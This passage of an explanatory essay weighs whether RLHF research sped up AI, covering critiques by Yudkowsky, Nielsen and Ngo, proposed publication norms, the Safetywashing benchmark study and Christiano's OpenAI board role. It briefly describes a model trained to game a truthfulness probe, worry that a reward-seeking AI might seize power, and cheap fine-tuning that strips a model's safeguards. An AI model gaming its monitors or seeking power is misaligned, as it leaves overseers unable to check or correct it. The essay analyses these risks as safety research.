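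Yudkowsky also rejected the methods that RLHF was supposed to lead to. One of these, amplification, rested on the idea that if a system that imitates people is safe, many such systems working together could be more capable and still safe. Yudkowsky objected that this hides the hard part of the problem in how the systems interact. Ngo agrees in *What just happened?* and adds that OpenAI's experiments soon departed from the theory. Christiano's case for amplification relied heavily on the safety of imitation, but OpenAI added RLHF in its papers because it performed better.

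A commenter on Christiano's post gave an example of how this could make a model less safe. Engineers use reinforcement learning to train a model to score as truthful on a probe, a tool that reads the model's internal activity. They then train a second model only to copy the first one's answers. The two models give the same answers, but the first will score as more truthful because its training rewarded a high score, so the probe is now less useful for checking it.

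Christiano shared the worry that an AI trained to seek reward might seize power to get it. But he thought most of the changes critics blamed on RLHF came from supervised fine-tuning, and that it was "kind of magical thinking" to believe predicting internet text was especially safe.

The complaint does not require MIRI's pessimism. A commenter on *What just happened?* argued that AI companies will fix visible problems anyway, because they need to. If safety researchers fix these problems early, AI advances faster, and the world gets no extra time to respond to the first alarming incident. It also loses years in which people could have worked on problems that companies ignore. Another commenter replied that a problem can be visible enough for a company to work on it, but not visible enough for governments to halt AI until someone solves it. In that case, early work could still make a difference,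 although probably a smaller one than it seems.

Yudkowsky reportedly praised the 2020 summarisation paper for studying how RLHF fails, which he called "unprecedented back then". His praise is compatible with this view, because he could value that work and still think RLHF itself solves nothing important. But it does count against the claim that the research taught people nothing about safety.

MIRI's history complicates its criticism. As Ngo understands it, the institute once used its doubts about current methods to justify trying to build general AI itself, on different theoretical foundations. So Christiano was looking for a way between two groups that both wanted to build general AI, despite its dangers, in order to make it safe.

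In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, the scientist Nielsen (2023) goes further than MIRI in thinking that even successful alignment may not help much. He compares alignment techniques to the systems that control when a nuclear bomb goes off. Nobody would build bombs that exploded at random, so by making the weapons usable, these systems create the threat of nuclear war. Alignment similarly makes AI more attractive to customers, investors and governments. Nielsen thinks that if ChatGPT had behaved like Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users could easily get to say terrible things, AI would still be getting minor mentions on the inside pages of newspapers.

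The comparison with Tay is not clear-cut, because ChatGPT was also vastly more capable than Tay. The AI boom continued after Sydney behaved badly in public, although ChatGPT had already started it by then. Marks thinks AI companies still compete mainly on intelligence, with alignment second.

Nielsen's other argument is that people can easily remove the safeguards. *ASI existential risk* (Nielsen, 2025) cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that a few hundred dollars of extra training made an openly available model far more helpful for making pandemic viruses. Nielsen thinks the main danger is the power that very capable AI would give to anyone, including governments and terrorists with their own ideas of what is safe. One developer's well-behaved model does little to reduce that danger, but the techniques behind it spread and bring the danger closer.

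Nielsen is torn over whether researchers should stop, because people learn much more from working on real systems than from abstract argument, and that work may be the only way to make AI safe. He admires the integrity of Christiano's retrospective but thinks Christiano is "only partially facing up" to how much his work will hasten dangerous AI.

### Ngo's charge of rationalisation

In *What just happened?*, Ngo writes that he can't reliably do the large-scale reasoning about consequences needed to know whether the acceleration was bad for the world. He instead criticizes how people reasoned. He uses "pessimization" for a tendency to produce the opposite of one's stated goals, and argues that nobody should trust people who have this tendency with great power, or trust a community that fails to hold them accountable.

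To justify a project by its effects, a researcher has to compare the real world with one in which the project never happened. Nobody can observe that other world, so the researcher is free to imagine whichever version makes the project look best. A job at a famous company gives people a strong reason to imagine it that way. One commenter compared the case for speeding up AI to accounting fraud, because people who make it credit the researcher with the good effects and call the bad ones inevitable. The comparison doesn't quite fit Christiano, who said that RLHF was bound to happen but still counted a few days of acceleration against himself.

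Ngo also describes how such reasoning spreads. Some research tries to solve the hard parts of alignment directly. Christiano joined OpenAI to do work that would make such research possible later, and people began to call that work alignment research too. Amodei could then justify building larger language models on the grounds that they would help work like Christiano's. Each step sounds reasonable, but the further the work gets from the original problem, the harder it is to check whether it helps.

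Some of Ngo's evidence for insincerity is weak. He recalls people at DeepMind arguing that language models were a safer path than agents trained by reinforcement learning, and he thinks nobody who really feared reinforcement learning would have pioneered RLHF. But someone could sincerely believe that an agent trained from scratch to seek reward is more dangerous than a language model that gets a little reinforcement learning at the end, with a penalty for diverging from the original model.

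Ngo has a better case about what Christiano left out. He says the original version of Christiano's retrospective did not mention ChatGPT and ignored the results of InstructGPT, a paper Christiano co-wrote. These omissions are hard to excuse in a post about whether RLHF mattered commercially. Yet Christiano discussed ChatGPT at length once Habryka raised it, offered numbers, and admitted a large forecasting error. Ngo gives him some credit for writing a retrospective at all, which few other influential people in the field have done.

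Ngo also faults Christiano for never publicly criticising OpenAI while working there, but says he did no better himself. While writing his post, Ngo discovered that he had once strongly downvoted an essay on the field's reluctance to criticise AI companies. He thinks he did so because he feared alienating OpenAI.

A commenter objected that Ngo has to ask how much harm the work did. The people he criticises had always accepted that speeding up AI was a harm but thought the benefits outweighed it, so he would have to compare the two to show that they reasoned badly. Ngo answered that he couldn't, because their arguments rest on comparisons that nobody can check. He points instead to signs of bias, such as a failure to update after ChatGPT. The commenter agreed that rationalisation can be the best explanation for arguments that are very bad or inconsistent over time, but was not persuaded that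 it was for Christiano's. Habryka says Christiano played down RLHF's commercial value both before and after ChatGPT, which looks more like stubbornness than a convenient change of mind.

The same commenter also thought "pessimization" should mean making things worse than if one had done nothing, not merely worse than if one had done something better. Effective altruists could have done more for animals if none of them had worked on the long-term future, but that doesn't mean they harmed animals. By this stricter definition, Ngo would have to show that alignment would be in better shape today if the researchers had never existed, which he has not done.

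Other commenters doubted that motives explain so much. People can sincerely believe that AI will do most alignment research, and those who do will worry less about advancing capabilities. Christiano and Hilton also left OpenAI for a small organisation doing theoretical alignment research, which would be unusual for people drawn to power. Ngo replied that after a few years at a company like OpenAI, people have less to gain by staying. One reader pointed out that Ngo's contrarian posts have brought him status and attention, so he may be following incentives too.

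Marks agreed that many things distort how people in his position judge their impact. He added that the effects of acting are easier to see than those of holding back, so action tends to look better in hindsight than it was. But he thought Ngo had assumed, rather than shown, that the work did almost no good.

Ngo then compared AI development to the years before the First World War, when leaders could give sensible-sounding reasons for arming even as they were all being swept towards disaster. Marks thought the comparison fitted people who want one company to win, but not those who are more like medics, or like weapons-targeting engineers who hope to spare civilians. Ngo liked the targeting analogy and extended it by imagining a movement in 1905 that warns of a terrible war. Its warnings inspire governments to set up new weapons departments, and some of its leaders join them to make weapons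 more precise. The weapons work so well that they attract hundreds of billions of dollars, and young people who want to prevent war now train as weapons engineers. By then, Ngo argued, the movement can no longer tell its sincere members from those who are rationalising or lying.

Marks took this to mean that he should stop calling his work AI safety, since companies use that name to recruit people for capabilities research. He thought the argument made a lot of sense but preferred to stay out of disputes between groups. Ngo replied that the name was a minor point compared with whether people reason in ways that incentives can easily corrupt. Marks has little evidence that would settle Ngo's doubts, because alignment researchers have no measure comparable to the civilian deaths an army can count before and after it adopts a new targeting system.

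## Norms proposed for research that may also advance capabilities

Researchers have to decide what to work on and publish long before anyone can settle whether the last decade of alignment research did more harm than good. Several people have proposed rules for making those decisions, and enough is now known about RLHF to ask what each rule would have changed.

### Withholding results

In 2018 MIRI stopped publishing most of its research. Under the policy announced in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, results stay inside the institute unless someone explicitly decides to release them, usually because they expect a specific benefit for safety. MIRI was working on problems that nobody yet knew how to state properly, and it found the consequences of such work hard to predict. It thought a successful theory of alignment could turn out to be like interval arithmetic, which tracks the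 upper and lower bounds of a calculation and so makes the result more trustworthy, but doesn't make computers any faster. It could also turn out to be like probability theory, which can't recognise a picture of a cat on its own but was central to how people discovered modern machine learning.

Another reason was psychological. MIRI's researchers had noticed themselves shying away from ideas whose effect on capabilities they hadn't thought through. They reported thinking more freely at retreats where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside the group.

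MIRI admitted that secrecy would make it harder to work with outsiders who cared about the same problems. In a comment on *What just happened?*, Marks objected more broadly that secrecy holds back science. Secrecy would have defeated the purpose of the 2017 RLHF paper, since Christiano wanted other researchers to take up the deeper problems. It also wouldn't have kept RLHF out of ChatGPT. OpenAI employed several of the method's developers and could have used it without publishing, so secrecy would mainly have slowed its competitors.

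Keeping a technique secret achieves little if somebody else soon has the same idea. Chain-of-thought prompting improves a model's answers by having it write out its reasoning first. Ngo writes that a researcher known as Janus knew of it over a year before it became mainstream, but didn't publicise it widely for fear of speeding up AI. Leo Gao, who pressed the open research group EleutherAI to keep quiet about it too, now doubts that this made any difference and isn't sure it would be worth doing again. The technique has also turned out to help safety, because people can monitor models' written reasoning.

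Perrigo reports in *Inside Anthropic* that the company finished training its first Claude chatbot in the summer of 2022. Amodei knew that releasing it could make Anthropic rich and famous, but he worried about the consequences and decided to wait. He said in the Council on Foreign Relations' CEO Speaker Series that the delay lasted about six months, and that Anthropic was unsure whether the model was safe and whether it wanted to start a race. In 2026 he told a podcast that Anthropic lost its market lead because of the decision, as NDTV reported. Much of this account comes from Amodei himself, and a commenter on *What just happened?* wanted to hear it from someone with less at stake.

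OpenAI launched ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, so only the first few months of Anthropic's delay could have held back a race. The same commenter wondered whether the world would be better off if Anthropic had gone first, because politicians and the public would now take Anthropic more seriously and OpenAI would have less power. If OpenAI had shown similar restraint, its researchers could have kept studying RLHF without setting off the rush of investment, at least until a competitor launched a comparable product.

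### Measuring the side effects

In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) proposed that safety researchers test each new method for both the safety property they want to improve and general capabilities, then show that the method improves the balance between the two. More cautious researchers would look for methods that leave capabilities roughly unchanged.

The paper uses training on human preferences as an example of what can go wrong. Users prefer smarter models, so training a model to satisfy them on tasks such as summarising and coding can make it more capable in general. The paper came out in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT. That makes it harder to argue that nobody could have foreseen a side effect on capabilities by then, although the paper didn't predict an investment race.

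Hendrycks and Mazeika also answered a version of Christiano's stepping-stone argument, that researchers must advance capabilities to study later safety problems. They replied that many other people are already advancing capabilities, so safety researchers can wait and study what those people build.

Yet RLHF might have passed their test. Reinforcement learning made InstructGPT worse on some standard benchmarks while contractors came to prefer its answers. By those measures, that looks like better alignment and somewhat weaker capabilities. But Habryka was complaining about how much easier the model had become to sell, which the benchmarks didn't measure. Marks objects on different grounds, that alignment and capabilities don't divide neatly. Researchers who study one keep running into questions about the other, and he thinks they do worse science if they avoid those questions.

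Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, applied the same idea to benchmarks. They wanted to know whether the models that score well on safety are simply the more capable ones. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capabilities benchmarks and rescaled them so that every benchmark had the same average and spread. They then looked for the weighted combination of benchmarks that best captured the differences between models. If $B$ is the table of rescaled scores, with one row per model, and $PC_1$ is the list of weights, then model $i$ gets

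$$\text{capabilities score}_i = (B \cdot PC_1)_i$$

This single number accounted for about 71% of the variation. Ren and colleagues ranked the models by it and by each safety benchmark, then calculated how well each safety ranking agreed with the first. A correlation of 100% means the order is identical, and a negative one means more capable models tended to be less safe.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capabilities |
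|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long texts (used in scalable oversight research) | 88.8% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers people would like, as judged by an AI | 78.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Wins users' votes against other models | 62.1% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resists prompts written to defeat its safeguards | −31.4% |
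| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology section | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Ren and colleagues found that capabilities benchmarks correlated with each other at 67.5% on average. By that standard, the two tests of human preference, MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, behaved much like ordinary capabilities tests. Around half of the safety benchmarks also behaved this way, as did the two they examined for scalable oversight, which RLHF was supposed to lead to.

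These figures compare finished models, so they don't isolate the effect of any training method and can't show that RLHF made models more capable. They do suggest that people prefer more capable models, which makes a high preference score poor evidence of progress on safety. The models date from 2024 or earlier. A reader of *What just happened?* asked a co-author of the study for figures on models from 2025 and 2026.

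Sometimes a better measure can separate safety from capabilities. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose one model gives every answer 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time, while another gives every answer 95% confidence and is right 95% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated. But the Brier score, a common measure on which lower is better, is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for the first model and 0.95 × 0.05 ≈ 0.05 for the second, because the second is more accurate. Among the chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while a measure of calibration error alone had a correlation of only 20.1%.

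Ren and colleagues want researchers to report how strongly scores on each new safety benchmark correlate with models' capabilities. They also argue that if a safety property improves anyway as models become more capable, researchers should work on something else.

### Leaving companies to solve their own problems

In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, Wei Dai (2025) reached a similar conclusion by considering what companies would do unprompted. Dai calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers understand it well enough that they probably won't deploy an AI until the problem looks solved, and illegible if they would probably deploy anyway. Solving a legible problem brings deployment forward and leaves less time for the illegible ones, so Dai thinks it may do more harm than good. Dai considers making an illegible problem legible almost as good as solving it. When asked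 for examples, Dai pointed to philosophical questions in alignment that AI researchers have shown little interest in.

RLHF shows how an illegible problem can become legible. Few researchers saw a use for it in 2017, but after GPT-3 any company that wanted to sell a language model could see that such models were bad at following instructions. Dai thinks researchers should move on once a problem becomes legible. By that standard, the 2017 paper is easier to defend than InstructGPT. In Dai's reconstruction, Christiano would answer with his stepping-stone argument. Dai would then ask whether Christiano could have aimed at problems even less legible than scalable oversight.

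A commenter doubted that leaders would hold back an AI because of an obvious problem. The Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with Elon Musk's company xAI about a week after xAI's chatbot, Grok, called itself "MechaHitler". If leaders deploy regardless, leaving obvious problems unsolved does little to delay deployment and makes the deployed systems worse. Another commenter thought that fear of advancing capabilities had scared researchers away from concrete ideas, and had slowed progress on neglected problems more than it had slowed AI.

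The LessWrong writer Raemon also relies on Dai's distinction in arguing that fixing visible problems early gains the world no extra time. Raemon assumes that commercially useful safety work is probably worse than useless unless there is a specific argument to the contrary. One commenter replied that a problem can get a company's attention without halting AI, but agreed that one researcher adds less to work that will eventually happen anyway. The commenter therefore thought most of Anthropic's technical staff would probably achieve a lot more at an outside or government evaluator. The commenter's weaker version of the argument is easier to accept because it doesn't depend on anyone halting AI.

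### Ngo's standards and the cost of restraint

Ngo proposes norms for how researchers make and explain their decisions. He distrusts arguments about marginal impact, and compares them to an investor's promise to ride a stock market bubble and sell before it bursts. He argues that people should choose as if they were also deciding for many others, because colleagues copy one another and because underestimating one's influence is worse than overestimating it. Anyone who followed this rule would be less likely to join a harmful company in the hope of limiting the damage. In 2022, the rule would also have kept alignment researchers from justifying a chatbot launch on the grounds that someone else would launch one anyway, at least if that someone was another alignment researcher.

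But the answer depends on what one imagines everybody doing. One commenter imagined that 15 years ago, everyone who feared extinction from AI had abandoned any work that might speed up AI development. The commenter thought that Google, Facebook and Nvidia would have carried on anyway, and that anyone warning politicians today would look like a total outsider. Another reader pointed out that this argument applies Ngo's own rule and reaches the opposite conclusion.

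Ngo also wants researchers to say publicly which beliefs a decision rests on, and to admit when a belief proves wrong or they change their minds. Christiano's forecasts of when amplification would be ready and what size of model debate would require were beliefs of this kind. If he had published them as conditions for continuing the work, colleagues could have asked by 2020 whether RLHF was still serving its purpose. He described both missed forecasts in 2023, after ChatGPT came out.

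Beliefs about what would otherwise have happened are much harder to check. Ngo would treat arguments that depend on them as rationalisation by default, unless the person has shown enough integrity for others to trust that they would blow the whistle on their employer. A commenter agreed that rationalisation is common but thought this standard would require too much conformity and rule out too many strategies that might do good. Ngo answered that people in the field should find an alternative or sit on a beach. The worry about conformity seems justified, because somebody would have to decide who has integrity, and people tend to see it in those who agree with them.

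Finally, Ngo expects people to give up money, prestige or power when integrity requires it, as he thinks MIRI and Janus did. He originally contrasted them with Amodei, whom he accused of being unwilling to hold back even OpenAI's scaling laws paper, which showed that language models improve predictably with size. He retracted this after commenters told him that OpenAI had held the paper back for about six months and that Amodei had reportedly opposed publishing it.

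Jan Kulveit sees a general problem in how rarely people get credit for steps they didn't take. In early 2023, his research group in Prague discussed how language models were limited by having nowhere to work things out, as people do on paper, and how software built around them could make them better agents. The group wrote none of this up and went back to theory. Kulveit thinks the group could otherwise have grown and made its members richer and better known. It had trouble keeping people and raising money until 2026. He also thinks most people who keep turning down rewards will eventually convince themselves that taking them is harmless, so he would rather change the incentives than rely on people making sacrifices.

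One commenter suggested publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of each withheld idea and revealing the idea once others had found it. Another commenter had considered this but thought that proving one had a good version of an idea would take too much work. Ngo replied to Kulveit that groups that reward restraint will achieve more in the long run, and that he is mainly trying to reach a small number of people. But one of Ngo's examples of integrity is Daniel Kokotajlo, who became well known by leaving OpenAI and warning about the risks. Kulveit pointed out that a wiser Kokotajlo who had never joined OpenAI would have struggled to get noticed.

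Marks's test is less demanding. He asks whether he would be glad for every AI developer to have his research, and takes a yes as good evidence that he isn't working mainly to help Anthropic win. He would also like rules requiring companies to spend a substantial share of their computing power on research they publish. RLHF passes his test easily, since Christiano's team published it and wanted others to build on it. But the test only identifies work that favours one company, and the complaint about RLHF is that it sped up the whole industry.

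### Independence from AI companies

Christiano returned to OpenAI in September 2026, when the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, appointed him to its board and to the committee that oversees safety and security across OpenAI. He also became a non-voting observer on the company's board. The announcement credits his foundational work on RLHF and describes him as an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate. He remains an adviser at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but will recuse himself there from all matters involving OpenAI and from every model evaluation.

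Christiano said he now saw a meaningful risk of AI accelerating so quickly that people permanently lose control of it. He put this risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He didn't think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce it to an acceptable level. But he thought OpenAI could reduce it significantly if it responded well, and said that his joining the company neither endorsed nor criticised its safety practices.

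Under OpenAI's agreement with California's attorney general, the safety committee can halt the release of a model. But one commenter pointed out that most of the danger comes from training a model and running it internally before release.

Ngo responded by resigning from Constellation, a centre in Berkeley where many AI safety researchers work. He considers Christiano the biggest influence on Constellation's strategy, and sees the board seat as a commitment not to speak plainly about AI companies. He wrote that ties to OpenAI had led both him and Christiano to behave in "low-integrity ways". Another commenter saw a reasonable division of labour, in which some thoughtful people give up their public voice to talk sense to powerful institutions while others stay independent. One critic who thinks it unethical to do technical work for OpenAI still found the board role defensible, and trusted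 Christiano to resign and say why if he changed his mind.

Marks is fairly pessimistic about influencing AI companies from inside, although he was writing about employees, who lack a board's formal powers. He expects the companies to depend less on their staff as AI takes over more of the research, and thinks it plausible that some safety researchers should move to outside organisations. The RLHF team could have worked outside a company with little disadvantage in 2017, when its experiments used simulated robots and video games. By 2020 it needed language models that few people outside the companies could train.

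The case for Christiano's government appointment depends on his being free to speak. A commenter pointed out that he had presumably signed OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement when he left in 2021, and had never mentioned it. By one account, the agreement was secret and lasted for life, and OpenAI could make a former employee's shares worthless if they revealed it. Christiano confirmed that he had signed the standard agreement and had not addressed it publicly. He gave a timeline and an analysis of what had gone wrong, but disputed the account's legal and practical conclusions. He also said he had no OpenAI shares when he joined the government and has none now.

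The critic who had defended the appointment found this reply pretty reasonable, and Christiano has less to lose by speaking out because he holds no shares. But Christiano published his 2023 defence of RLHF after signing an agreement not to disparage the company that turned RLHF into a product, and he didn't tell readers about the agreement. There is no sign that it changed what he wrote, but readers should have been able to take it into account.
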